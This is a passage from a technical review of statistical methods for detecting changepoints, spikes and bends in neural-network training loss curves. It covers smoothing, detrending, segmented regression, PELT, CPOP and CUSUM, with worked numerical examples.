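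s(t) = w s(t - 1) + (1 - w) y(t)

Here y is the raw loss and w is the smoothing weight. If the raw noise is independent, the smoothed noise is an AR(1) process with r = w. A weight of 0.99 therefore reduces noise of 0.02 nats to 0.0014 nats, but gives neighbouring values a correlation of 0.99.

A test that treats smoothed loss values as independent counts the reduction in noise twice. It would give the average of 10,000 smoothed values a standard error of 0.000014 nats, when the true standard error is about 0.0002 nats, the same as for the raw data, because smoothing adds no information. Estimating the noise from first differences makes the calculated standard error another ten times too small. The smoothed noise drifts up and down over hundreds of steps, and because the test underestimates the standard error, it reports many of these drifts as changepoints.

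Smoothing also distorts real features. With a weight of 0.99, a sudden jump becomes a gradual change that is only 63 per cent complete after 100 steps. A single value 0.3 nats too high raises the smoothed curve by 0.003 nats, twice the smoothed noise, and the effect takes hundreds of steps to fade. Published curves can be smoothed much more heavily. *Scaling Collapse* plots some of its curves with a half-life of 1 per cent of the run, equivalent to a weight of 0.9993 for a run of 100,000 steps.

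Using the raw log avoids these problems. If only the smoothed log is available, keeping one value in every 500 reduces the correlation between successive kept values to below 0.01 for a smoothing weight of 0.99. When Karlov and Kravatskiy set an alarm threshold, they included smoothed copies of logs from unchanged runs among their control runs to guard against smoothing artefacts.

### Spikes

Developers count spikes in several ways. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, defines a spike score as the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from a rolling average of the last 1,000 values. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) used a lower threshold of 3.2 running standard deviations above the running mean. Independent normal noise would cross that threshold about 69 times in 100,000 steps.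 The rule therefore required more than one crossing within 10 steps, but it still produced some false positives.

A large spike can hide the next one by inflating the standard deviation. The spike in the earlier illustration starts at 0.3 nats and shrinks by a factor of e every 20 steps. If the standard deviation is computed from the same 1,000 values as the rolling average, this spike raises it from 0.02 to 0.036 nats. A second spike of 0.2 nats would then score about 5.4 instead of 10, and a threshold of seven would miss it.

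*K2-V2* (2025) avoids most of this effect by measuring how far the loss is from a rolling median, in units based on the median deviation from it. It computes the rolling median over about 1 per cent of training and flags distances above 5 units. *K2-Horizon* (2026) applies the same rule to a family of models and finds that spikes persist late into training, so removing only the early ones is not enough.

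A rolling baseline also stops flagging a loss that stays high, because the median rises to the new level once high values fill half the window. *EnergyCal* (2026) therefore reports the maximum training loss after warm-up and the final validation loss alongside its spike counts. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) uses the lowest loss so far as its baseline, which cannot rise, and classes a run as diverged if the loss stays more than 0.5 nats above that baseline for at least 600 consecutive steps.

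How long a spike lasts also affects whether it is safe to ignore. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect the model, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to near chance. Some narrow spikes come from very few tokens. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) found that a small subset of tokens, with losses above 100 nats, accounted for most of the height of fast spikes. In a batch of 524,000 tokens, about 1,600 such tokens would raise the average loss by 0.3 nats.

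An analyst can mask a spike by leaving out its values, or keep them and limit their influence, for example by fitting the curve with the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of small residuals but only linearly with large ones. With a cut-off of 0.03 nats, a residual of 0.3 nats has the same influence on the fit as one of 0.03 nats, whereas under squared error it would have ten times as much.

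Masking can delete a real change. After a sudden drop of 0.3 nats, every value lies 15 standard deviations below the old level. A rule that flags both high and low values against a 1,000-step rolling median could mask the new level for up to 500 steps. Masking only temporary rises avoids this. The Huber loss keeps every value but reduces the influence of outlying ones, so a lasting drop is still detected, but a real, brief drop loses most of its weight.

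A spike may accompany a structural change. Karlov and Kravatskiy cite Thilak and colleagues, who saw spikes in training loss at transitions where the features entering a classifier changed rapidly and validation accuracy often improved. Masking those spikes would remove the clearest sign of when the transitions happened. A published curve may also lack spikes that occurred. The *K2-V2* developers erased some by restarting from an earlier checkpoint, so their final curve joins pieces from different branches of training.

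### Removing the trend

A power law with a floor, L₀ + A t^(-α), has only three constants, so it can't follow a bump of 2,000 steps in a run of 100,000. This makes it a good background for finding such a bump, but it may not fit the rest of the curve. *Scaling Collapse* found that a formula of this kind fitted runs at a constant learning rate when the first billion tokens were left out, but failed under most schedules that change the rate.

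A poorly fitted trend leaves long waves in the residuals, and a test may detect these as kinks. Even small waves matter when there are many data points. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the average of 1,000 residuals has a standard error of about 0.0006 nats, so an error of 0.005 nats in the trend would be about eight standard errors.

Local smoothing can fit almost any trend, but it can also fit the bump. The table shows what remains after subtracting a centred moving average from the illustrative curve at step 10,000. The bump is an S-shaped drop of 0.05 nats with a time constant of 500 steps. The last column shows the moving average's error on the curve without the bump, which arises because the average of a convex curve over a window is higher than its value at the window's centre.

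| Width of moving average, in steps | Largest residual left by the bump, in nats | Error from the curve's own bend, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0004 |
| 5,000 | 0.0093 | 0.0026 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.011 |

The narrowest average absorbs more than 98 per cent of the bump. The widest leaves much more of it, but its own error is nearly as large. Fitting the trend only to data on either side of the suspected bump prevents the absorption, as long as the researcher doesn't choose the excluded stretch by searching the curve for its most suspicious part.

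The random walk that Romano and colleagues use for the mean is another flexible trend. A jump can stand out because it happens in a single step, but the random walk can reproduce a drop spread over 2,200 steps through small moves. They also show that, with a random walk present, data far from a candidate changepoint add almost no evidence about it, so lengthening the segments eventually stops helping.

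Local smoothing also distorts the estimate of correlation. Shoeb and colleagues examined the losses of individual images, recorded once per epoch, in an image classifier. After subtracting a five-point moving average, they measured correlations of -0.298 between neighbouring epochs and -0.348 between epochs two apart. Independent noise put through the same filter gives -0.30 and -0.35, so the filter accounts for these correlations. When they subtracted a straight-line trend instead, the correlations were about -0.02, close to the small bias of that method. This supports treating a single image's losses in different epochs as independent, but it doesn't support the same assumption for batch averages at neighbouring steps.

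Repeating an analysis with different trends removed shows how much the result depends on the choice of trend. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) does this for correlations between two series, removing linear, quadratic and logarithmic trends in turn and also trying local smoothing. It treats separate runs, not the checkpoints within a run, as independent observations, so a single run that drifts does not count as many pieces of evidence.

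A control run can provide a trend without any formula. If it uses the same schedule and the same batches in the same order, subtracting its loss also removes much of the batch noise. If the batches differ, subtraction doubles the variance of independent noise. Runs of models of other sizes may also work as controls. In *Scaling Collapse*, suitably scaled curves from models of different sizes agreed more closely during learning-rate decay than curves from one model trained with different random seeds. But if the control forms induction heads at the same point, subtraction removes the bump they cause.

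### The Multi-Power Law

When the learning rate changes during a run, the trend needs a formula that includes it. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, propose

L(t) = L₀ + A (S₁(t) + S_W)^(-α) - LD(t)

S₁(t) is the sum of the learning rates from the end of warm-up to step t, and S_W is the sum during warm-up, when the rate rises from zero. The first two terms are a power law with a floor, with summed learning rate in place of the step number. The last term is the extra reduction in loss from lowering the learning rate:

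LD(t) = B Σ (η_(k-1) - η_k) [1 - (C η_k^(-γ) S_k(t) + 1)^(-β)]

The sum runs over all steps k up to t, and S_k(t) adds up the learning rates from step k to step t. Each cut in the learning rate contributes in proportion to its size. The term in square brackets starts near zero and approaches one as training continues, so the benefit of a cut builds gradually.

Luo and colleagues derived this shape from runs with a single cut in the learning rate. When the rate fell from 3 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-5 after 8,000 steps, the extra reduction in loss grew to about 0.09 nats and then levelled off. That is almost twice the height of the bump in the table above, and a trend fitted without the schedule would leave it in the residuals.

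Luo and colleagues fitted the law's seven constants to the loss curves of two or three runs, using the Huber loss. They then predicted the loss of runs with other schedules, some three times as long. For models of 25 million to 400 million parameters, the typical error (root mean square) was between 0.005 and 0.007 nats, mostly on validation loss. The losses of three runs of the smallest model that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats, so most of the error came from the law. Predictions were less accurate for long runs and high peak learning rates.

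These errors limit how small a change the law can help detect. A bump of 0.05 nats would be much larger than the errors, but a lasting shift of 0.003 nats could be a fault in the formula. The law also has no term for a change in the training data. If its seven constants are fitted to the run under test, they can absorb part of a real change, so it is safer to fit them to control runs and use the fitted law to predict the run under test.

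## Finding breaks after the run: segmented regression and penalised segmentation

Once a run has finished, a researcher can compare the loss before and after every candidate step. The simplest model is two straight lines that meet at an unknown step. It is easy to fit, but the fitted break is hard to interpret, because searching for the best break makes chance features look significant and an ordinary loss curve bends even without a break.

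### Fitting one kink

Segmented regression with a single kink uses the hinge model

y(t) = a + b t + c (t - τ)₊ + noise

The term (t - τ)₊ is zero up to step τ and equals t - τ afterwards. The intercept is a, the slope before the break is b, and the slope after it is b + c. The two lines meet at τ, so the model allows a kink but not a jump.

If τ is known, ordinary least squares gives the other three constants directly. A grid search fits a, b and c for each candidate τ and keeps the τ with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Candidates close to either end of the data are best left out, because only a few noisy values would determine the slope on the short side.

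The statistician Vito Muggeo proposed a quicker method in 2003. It starts from a guess τ₀ and adds a fourth variable to the regression, equal to -1 after τ₀ and 0 before it. The coefficient g of this variable measures a gap between the two lines at τ₀. If the guess is wrong, the lines fit best with a gap, and the size of the gap shows how far to move the guess:

new τ = τ₀ + g/c

The procedure repeats until the gap is close to zero. It needs far fewer regressions than a full grid search, but it can stop at a break that is only locally optimal. When c is small, dividing by it can also put the next guess outside the range of the data. Starting from several guesses, or from the best point on a coarse grid, reduces both risks.

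Even a large kink is hard to locate exactly. For a kink in the middle of the data, with n values on each side and independent noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of τ is about (σ/|c|)√(8/n). With n = 1,000, the standard error would be about 95 steps for a kink that doubled the slope of the illustrative curve at step 10,000.

### Testing a break that was searched for

Most regression software reports a t statistic for c, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. If the researcher chose τ before seeing the data, the t statistic falls outside ±1.96 by chance in 5 per cent of series with no break. If the researcher searched for τ, the reported t statistic comes from the candidate that looked most like a break, so it falls outside that range more often. The usual theory does not cover this case because when c is zero there is no break, and so no true τ for the estimate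 to approach.

Robert Davies derived an upper bound on the false-alarm rate for problems of this type. The bound adds the chance of exceeding the threshold at the first candidate to the expected number of times the statistic crosses the threshold as τ moves through the rest. For the hinge model with independent normal noise and many data points, the bound for a threshold u is

2Φ(-u) + (V/π) e^(-u²/2)

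where Φ is the normal distribution function and V measures how much the statistic can vary over the search. If the search covers the fraction of the data from ε to 1 - ε, V works out at √3 ln((1 - ε)/ε). Searching the middle 80 per cent gives V = 3.8. The bound at u = 1.96 is then 23 per cent, and the threshold has to rise to about 2.60 to bring it down to 5 per cent.

A sup-F test compares the largest F statistic over all candidate breaks with a critical value calculated for that maximum. Donald Andrews tabulated such values in 1993. For a jump in an otherwise level series, the 5 per cent critical value is just under 9 when the search covers the middle 70 per cent of the series, compared with 3.84 when the break's position is known in advance. The correction is larger than for a kink because the jump statistic changes more erratically from one candidate to the next, so its maximum is more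 likely to be large by chance.

Simulation can replace both formulas. The researcher fits an unbroken trend, adds artificial noise with the same size and correlation as the real residuals, and runs the whole search on the result. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the best candidate break looks when there is no real break. The method works for any trend and any search if the simulation repeats every step of the real analysis, including trend removal.

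### How small a kink can be

The precision of c follows from how much of the hinge a straight line cannot reproduce. Place the break at zero, with n values on each side. The hinge can then be written as t/2 + |t|/2. The regression's intercept and slope absorb t/2 and the average of |t|/2, which is n/4. What remains is |t|/2 - n/4, and its squares add up to about n³/24 over the 2n values. The standard error of c is σ divided by the square root of that sum, or

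σ √(24/n³)

Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz (2016), in *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection*, use the same leftover shape, scaled to unit length, to measure the evidence for a kink. The variance of a kink's estimated size falls with the cube of n, the length of the data, so doubling n divides its standard error by 2.8, compared with 1.4 for a jump.

With σ = 0.02 nats and n = 1,000, five standard errors are about 1.55 × 10^-5 nats per step. The slope of the illustrative curve at step 10,000 is 1.9 × 10^-5, so a kink is detectable in 2,000 steps of data only if it changes the slope by at least about four fifths. Correlated noise would increase the smallest detectable change.

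Longer stretches of data give more precision, but even a curve without a break bends more over them. If the curve's second derivative is q, fitting a hinge to it gives a slope change of about q × n, although there is no break. The table compares this false kink with the detection limit at step 10,000.

| Values on each side | Five standard errors, in nats per step | False kink from the curve's own bend |
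|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.55 × 10^-5 | 0.25 × 10^-5 |
| 2,000 | 0.55 × 10^-5 | 0.50 × 10^-5 |
| 4,000 | 0.19 × 10^-5 | 1.07 × 10^-5 |

At n = 4,000 the false kink is about 28 standard errors from zero. The two quantities are equal at around n = 2,100, so on the raw curve a hinge test cannot reliably find kinks much smaller than 30 per cent of the slope. Because the curve is convex, the false kink always looks like a slowing of the fall. Ordinary flattening therefore cannot produce a significant kink towards a steeper fall, though it will make such a kink look smaller than it is. Subtracting a well-fitted trend first removes most of the false kink and lets the test use longer stretches.

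### Two straight lines on logarithmic axes

A power law is a straight line on a plot of log loss against log step number only if it has no floor. The illustrative curve has a floor, so its slope on those axes flattens from -0.116 at step 1,000 to -0.072 at step 10,000 and -0.041 at step 100,000. The loss above the floor follows the same power law throughout, but it makes up a shrinking share of the total.

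Between steps 1,000 and 100,000, two straight lines with slopes of about -0.092 and -0.054, meeting at step 10,000, match this bend with a typical error of 0.3 per cent, even though the curve has no break. A close fit by two lines is therefore weak evidence that training has two phases.

Mircea and colleagues argue that language models do pass through such a break, which they call loss deceleration. They trained six models of 14 million to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps each, with batches of half a million tokens. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps and then stayed constant. They also analysed the published loss curves of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, two larger open models. To each curve they fitted a smoothly broken power law with one break:

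L(t) = b t^(-c₀) [1 + (t/d₁)^(1/f₁)]^(-c₁ f₁)

Well before step d₁, the loss falls as t^(-c₀), and well after it as t^(-(c₀ + c₁)). The constant f₁ sets how gradual the change is. The general formula has a floor, but Mircea and colleagues set it to zero to make the fitting stable. Before fitting, they smoothed the training loss with a moving average whose window grows with the step number, and sampled points evenly on the logarithmic axis.

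The table gives their results. The last column, calculated from f₁, is the factor by which the step number grows during the middle 80 per cent of the slope change.

| Model | Break step | Loss at the break | Exponent before | Exponent after | Width of the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.17 | 0.013 | 2.4 |
| 37M | 5,900 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 2.9 |
| 78M | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.21 | 0.020 | 3.6 |
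| 144M | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.21 | 0.023 | 4.5 |
| 285M | 5,300 | 3.14 | 0.22 | 0.025 | 6.9 |
| 472M | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.23 | 0.035 | 5.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 28 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.28 | 0.053 | 28 |

The loss at the break is the height at which the two straight lines cross. Larger models generally reach the break at a lower loss and improve faster after it. Extending the second line to the end of training predicts the final loss to within about 1 per cent. In the smallest model the bend is fairly abrupt, lasting from roughly step 3,800 to step 9,200. In OLMo-1B it lasts from about step 700 to step 20,000, so a single break step gives little information about when the change happened.

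### Does the break improve on a floor?

Mircea and colleagues do not compare their fit with an unbroken power law that has a floor. That law is in fact a special case of their formula. Setting c₁ = -c₀ and f₁ = 1/c₀ turns it into

L(t) = b t^(-c₀) + b d₁^(-c₀)

whose second term is a constant floor. Fitted to the illustrative curve, the formula would match it perfectly and report a break at step 214, which is simply where the loss above the floor equals the floor. An estimate of d₁ on its own is therefore no evidence of a break.

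With the exponents in the table, a floor law would need a fitted width f₁ between about 3.6 and 5.9. The actual fits range from 0.20 in the smallest model to 0.76 in the two OLMo models, so the curves bend much more sharply than floor laws with the same early exponents. A floor law with a larger exponent would bend faster, but even the exponent of 0.76 that Kaplan and colleagues found corresponds to an f₁ of about 1.3. A plain floor law probably does not describe the full curves, especially those of the small models.

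Several features of the fits make it hard to conclude more. The fitted formula gives losses of 18 to 27 nats at step 1. Even 18 nats is the loss of a uniform guess among more than 60 million tokens, so the formula cannot describe the start of training, although the early data help to determine c₀. The typical error of the fits, 0.8 to 1.5 per cent, is also several times larger than the error of two straight lines on the unbroken illustrative curve. The reported standard errors for f₁ are only 0.02 to 0.04, but ordinary curve fitting ignores the strong correlation that smoothing creates between neighbouring points. A fairer test would fit both laws to the steps after warm-up and compare their predictions for later steps that neither fit had used.

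The break step also depends on the learning rate. OLMo-7B breaks later than OLMo-1B, against the general trend, and Mircea and colleagues attribute this to its longer warm-up of 5,000 steps. Its fitted break, at step 4,600, falls before the warm-up ends. When they retrained their own six models with a learning rate that declined along a cosine curve, the fitted breaks came 700 to 1,400 steps earlier. By step 6,000 that schedule has lowered the rate by less than 0.1 per cent, so the shift must come mostly from the effect of the later part of the curve on the fit. Changing the optimiser had a much larger effect. In a separate comparison on a 144-million-parameter model, the break came at about step 5,650 with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and at about step 1,570 with Muon, a newer one.

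Their other evidence is that worsening on some tokens increasingly cancelled improvement on others, which they measured by comparing steps t and 2t. During deceleration, the average size of the change per token fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, which slows progress by a factor of 1.5. Cancellation had a larger effect, as the fraction of the change left uncancelled fell to a tenth of its earlier value. Together, the two effects reduce the improvement in loss about fifteenfold.

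The cancellation formula is an exact identity, so it shows where the slowdown appears but not what caused it. If token losses keep fluctuating while overall progress slows for any reason, cancellation must rise. Mircea and colleagues go beyond the identity by showing that the gradients of different tokens also come to oppose one another at about the same time. This supports a real change in the course of training, but it does not establish a structural change because none of these measurements identifies a new circuit or a new way of computing.

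### Several breaks: penalised cost and PELT

A run may contain several breaks, and the researcher rarely knows how many. Least squares alone cannot decide, because every extra break improves the fit. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, describe the usual solution, which charges a penalty β for each break and minimises

(misfit of all segments) + β × (number of breaks)

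For normal noise with known standard deviation σ, the misfit is the sum of squared residuals divided by σ². A common penalty is 2 ln n, where n is now the total number of values. With 2,000 values the penalty is 15.2, so the method keeps a kink at a given step only if its slope change is at least √15.2, or 3.9, standard errors from zero.

A series of n values has 2^(n-1) possible segmentations, too many to try one by one. For jumps, dynamic programming finds the best one exactly. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s values, and C(t, s) the misfit of one constant level fitted to the values after t and up to s. Then

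F(s) = the minimum over t < s of F(t) + C(t, s) + β

If the last break is at t, the best arrangement of earlier breaks does not depend on anything after t. We can therefore find the best segmentation of the first s points for each s from 1 to n in turn, using a number of operations proportional to n².

The PELT algorithm (Pruned Exact Linear Time) of Killick and colleagues saves work by discarding candidates for the last break. If F(t) + C(t, s) is at least F(s), then for any later endpoint a segmentation whose last break is at s will do at least as well as one whose last break is at t, so the algorithm can drop t for good and still give the exact answer. The running time grows in proportion to n if the number of breaks grows with the data. Killick and colleagues point out that the number of breaks need not grow when a fixed period is sampled more finely, as happens when the loss is logged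 more often. With few breaks, PELT discards few candidates and its running time can approach n².

A larger problem is that PELT for jumps assumes a level series between breaks. It has to approximate a falling curve by a staircase. If the slope is k, the best step length ℓ balances the misfit within each step against the penalty:

ℓ³ = 6βσ²/k²

With β = 23, the best segment length at step 10,000 of the illustrative curve is about 540 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 100,000, PELT would report about 90 jumps, although the curve has none. Avoiding these false jumps requires removing the trend first or using a model that allows slopes.

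Differencing the series turns a change of slope in the loss into a change of level in the differences, but Fearnhead and Grose (2022) show in *cpop* that PELT locates changes poorly on such data. This is because the average of the differences over a stretch depends only on the first and last loss values, since everything between them cancels. With n = 1,000 values on each side, comparing two such averages gives the slope change a standard error of 4.9 × 10^-5 nats per step in the illustrative noise. The hinge model uses every value and is sixteen times more precise.

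### CPOP and Narrowest-Over-Threshold

Binary segmentation, an obvious way of finding several jumps, fails for kinks. It finds the best single break, splits the data there and repeats the search on each part. Baranowski and colleagues give the example of a signal that rises until time 350, stays level until 650 and then falls. The best single kink is at 500, far from both real ones, so the method splits the data in the wrong place before it continues the search.

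PELT's dynamic programming fails for a different reason. The lines on either side of a kink have to meet, so the best fit before the kink depends on the fit after it. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) solves this with an algorithm called CPOP. For each step, CPOP stores the lowest cost as a function of the fitted line's height at that step. This works because the two sides can be fitted independently once the kink's position and height are fixed. Each stored function is the pointwise minimum of a set of parabolas, and CPOP discards any parabola that is nowhere the lowest.

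CPOP finds the exact best fit made of connected straight lines. It took a few minutes on a series of more than 10,000 observations with over 100 kinks. When Fearnhead and Grose held the number of kinks fixed, computing time grew roughly as n^2.5, where n is the length of the series, so a log ten times as long would take about 300 times as long to process. They show that starting with a coarse search can reduce this time. In a series of 6,400 values, they first allowed kinks only at every sixteenth position, then searched closely around the 38 candidates this produced. This found the same number of kinks as the full search, each within two positions of where the full search put it, and took between a tenth and a hundredth of the computation.

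Their version of CPOP also accepts uneven spacing and a different noise level for each value, both of which occur when someone averages a loss curve over bins of growing width. In one simulated series whose noise grew over time, assuming constant noise produced two false kinks in the noisier part. CPOP also reported false kinks when the noise was heavy-tailed, finding 11 kinks where there were three, mostly in tight clusters around outliers. Requiring at least 10 steps between kinks removed the clusters, but a minimum of 40 made CPOP miss a real kink.

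When the noise is positively correlated, the penalty needs to be larger than 2 ln n. Fearnhead and Grose recommend running CPOP over a range of penalties and plotting the misfit against the number of kinks. Adding a real kink should reduce the misfit sharply and adding a spurious one only a little, so the right number is where the plot bends. This worked in their example with ten real kinks and correlated noise, but those kinks were large. A single faint kink in a loss curve might not produce a visible bend.

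Narrowest-Over-Threshold, the method of Baranowski and colleagues, instead examines many randomly chosen stretches of the data. In each one, it finds the best single kink and measures the evidence for it. Among the stretches where the evidence exceeds a threshold, it picks the shortest, because a short stretch is unlikely to contain two kinks. It places a break there and repeats the procedure on either side. For the method to find every kink, the smallest slope change, multiplied by the shortest gap between kinks raised to the power 1.5, has to exceed a multiple of √(ln n). The standard error of a single kink depends on length in the same way.

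In simulations by Maidstone and colleagues, Narrowest-Over-Threshold located kinks well but estimated the underlying curve less accurately than CPOP. Narrowest-Over-Threshold has an advantage on long logs because its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the data.

Both methods still assume straight lines between breaks. On the raw illustrative curve from step 1,000 to step 100,000, CPOP with the usual penalty would need about 15 kinks to follow the bend. That is far fewer than the 90 false jumps, but none of the kinks is a changepoint. Logarithmic axes reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the loss floor keeps the curve from being straight.

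### PELT on nineteen checkpoints

Changepoint software will run on almost any series, even a very short one. In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) applied PELT to a measurement taken from inside two Pythia models during training. At each checkpoint, Rahbar used simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties from each layer's activations, then fitted an S-shaped curve to their accuracy from the first layer to the last. The measurement is the steepness of this curve. A high value means that the properties become readable over just a few layers.

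The series had 19 checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000, with the gaps roughly doubling. In the 410-million-parameter model, PELT placed a break at step 256, where the average steepness rose from 39.6 to 66.0. Rahbar interprets this as a phase transition that occurs before induction heads form. PELT found no break in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

One value may account for the whole increase. At step 1,000 the steepness peaked near 300, the cap Rahbar imposed on the fits, and Rahbar calls the peak a likely artefact of noisy fitting. The segment after the break contains ten checkpoints with a mean of 66. If one of them is 300, the other nine average about 40, which is also the average before the break. From step 4,000 onwards the steepness mostly lay between 10 and 30, lower than at the start.

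The settings made such a result more likely. Rahbar required at least three checkpoints per segment, so PELT had to group a single extreme value with its neighbours. The squared-error cost normally used to detect changes in level would also give that value great weight. Rahbar does not state the penalty, so readers cannot judge how much evidence the break required. Rahbar describes the break as significant, but PELT minimises a cost and does not calculate a significance level.

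The uneven spacing of the checkpoints also makes the timing of the break uncertain. PELT for jumps uses only the order of the values, so it treats the 128 steps between the checkpoints around the break the same as the 79,000 steps between the last two. It could place even a real change only between neighbouring checkpoints, and a gradual change could look sudden. A minimum check would be to repeat the analysis without the value at step 1,000, and on several training runs.

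### The largest second difference

A simpler rule skips model fitting altogether. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* defines the break in a measurement f as the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) - f(t)] - [f(t) - f(t - Δ)]

for a chosen distance Δ. The expression compares the change just after t with the change just before it. For a score that rises during training, the maximum marks where the rise speeds up most. For a falling loss, it marks where the fall slows most, so finding the start of a drop requires the minimum instead.

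The rule has no threshold, and every series has a maximum, so it always returns a point. On the illustrative curve without noise, it returns the earliest step it can evaluate, because the curve bends most there. If the search starts at step 10,000 with Δ = 1,000, the curve contributes at most about 0.0025 nats to the second difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats in each logged value adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.049 nats to the second difference. The largest second difference over the next 90,000 steps would typically be about 0.2 nats, so noise would almost entirely determine where the rule reports a break.

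The rule is useful for dating a change that other evidence has already established, and several studies of internal change use it this way. Averaging the loss around each of the three points reduces noise. Agreement between training runs with different random seeds suggests that the maximum is not due to noise, which would put it at a different step each time, but the runs may still share a cause such as the learning-rate schedule. Using the rule to test whether a break exists requires comparing the maximum with the maxima from simulated curves that have no break.

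### Tests for bumps

On a convex curve, the expected second difference is never negative, so a clearly negative value is evidence of a bump. This test assumes only that the undisturbed curve is convex on the chosen axes, and needs no formula for the trend.

A general test of convexity fits the best convex curve of any shape to the data by least squares, then measures how much better a flexible curve that need not be convex fits. To find out how large the improvement would be by chance, the researcher simulates data from the fitted convex curve and repeats both fits. The test covers the whole run, which protects against choosing a suspicious stretch by eye, but it loses power if the bump occupies a small part of a long curve.

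A local version averages the loss in each of three neighbouring blocks of m steps, adds the two outer averages and subtracts twice the middle one. With independent noise, the result has a standard error of σ√(6/m). The table applies this to the illustrative curve with an S-shaped drop of 0.05 nats at step 10,000 and a time constant of 500 steps. The blocks are close to where the drop bends the curve downward most sharply.

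| Block width, in steps | Contribution of the drop, in nats | Contribution of the background | Total, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | -0.004 | 0.001 | -1.6 |
| 1,000 | -0.013 | 0.003 | -6.4 |
| 2,000 | -0.027 | 0.014 | -12 |
| 4,000 | -0.023 | 0.063 | +52 |

The bump is visible only at intermediate block widths. Blocks of 500 steps leave too much noise, and blocks of 4,000 steps are so wide that the ordinary flattening of the curve outweighs the drop. A researcher who did not know how long the drop lasted could easily choose the wrong width.

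SiZer, introduced by Probal Chaudhuri and J. S. Marron in 1999, avoids choosing a single smoothing width. It smooths the data by many different amounts and calculates a confidence interval for the slope at every position for each amount. A coloured map then shows where the slope is significantly positive, where it is significantly negative, and where its sign is uncertain. This map is of little use for loss curves, because their slope is negative almost everywhere, but the same procedure applied to the second derivative shows where the curve bends significantly downwards. There, the drop in the table would appear as a patch around step 9,000 at intermediate amounts of smoothing. The confidence intervals have to allow for the number of positions and widths examined, and for correlation in the noise, or the map will show patches even on a curve that is convex throughout.

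## Detecting a change while training is running

The methods in the last section compare the loss before and after a candidate break. While training is still running, there are few or no values after the break to compare. After each logged value, an online detector has to either raise an alarm or not. Later data may show that an alarm was false, but someone may already have acted on it.

An early alarm lets developers save extra checkpoints during a transition or stop a run that is going wrong. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) covers a different use, detecting during training that the task itself has changed. Every detector needs some data from after a change before it can report one, so developers who want a checkpoint from just before the change have to keep recent checkpoints for at least as long as the expected detection delay.

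Preparing the data is also harder during training. The trend has to come from control runs or earlier steps, and nobody can tell whether a rise in loss is a spike until some time after it begins. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) write in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* that an online method should use a fixed amount of memory and process values as fast as they arrive. A training step of a large model takes seconds, so speed is rarely a problem for one loss curve, but it could be for someone tracking the loss on thousands of groups of tokens.

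### CUSUM

The standard online detector for a lasting shift is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let z be the standardised residual, here the trend minus the loss, divided by the noise's standard deviation σ. A positive z means that the loss is lower than expected. The sum starts at zero and follows

S(t) = max(0, S(t - 1) + z(t) - k)

The detector raises an alarm when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. The constant k, called the slack, pulls S back towards zero when nothing has changed. If the average residual shifts to δ, S changes by δ - k per step on average.

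The eight residuals below come from a worked example in Montana State University's course notes, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. The slack is 0.5, the threshold is 5 and the sum starts at zero.

| Step | Residual z | z - k | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | -0.9 | -1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
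| 7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.1 (alarm) |

At step 2 the sum would have been -0.9, so the rule sets it to zero. The alarm comes from six positive residuals in a row, though no single residual reaches 3. The last step where the sum was zero also gives an estimate of when the change began, here just after step 2.

The slack k comes from a likelihood ratio. If the residuals average 0 before the change and μ after it, each residual z adds μ(z - μ/2) to the logarithm of the ratio. Dividing by μ gives z - k, with k = μ/2. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative is equivalent to trying every possible starting step and keeping the one with the largest sum, because the best candidate cannot begin with a stretch that lowers the sum. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed that, for a known shift in independent noise and high thresholds, essentially no detector with the same false alarm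 rate has a shorter worst-case delay. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews Lorden's work and its extensions.

That guarantee depends on knowing the size of the shift. With the settings above, a jump of 0.05 nats (2.5σ) on the illustrative curve triggers an alarm after about three steps. A shift of 0.005 nats (0.25σ) is smaller than the slack, so the sum still tends to fall and reaches the threshold only when noise pushes it up. A slack of 0.125 and a threshold of about 13 would detect the smaller shift in about 80 steps on average, with a similar rate of false alarms. Raising h increases the average run length but delays the detection of real changes.

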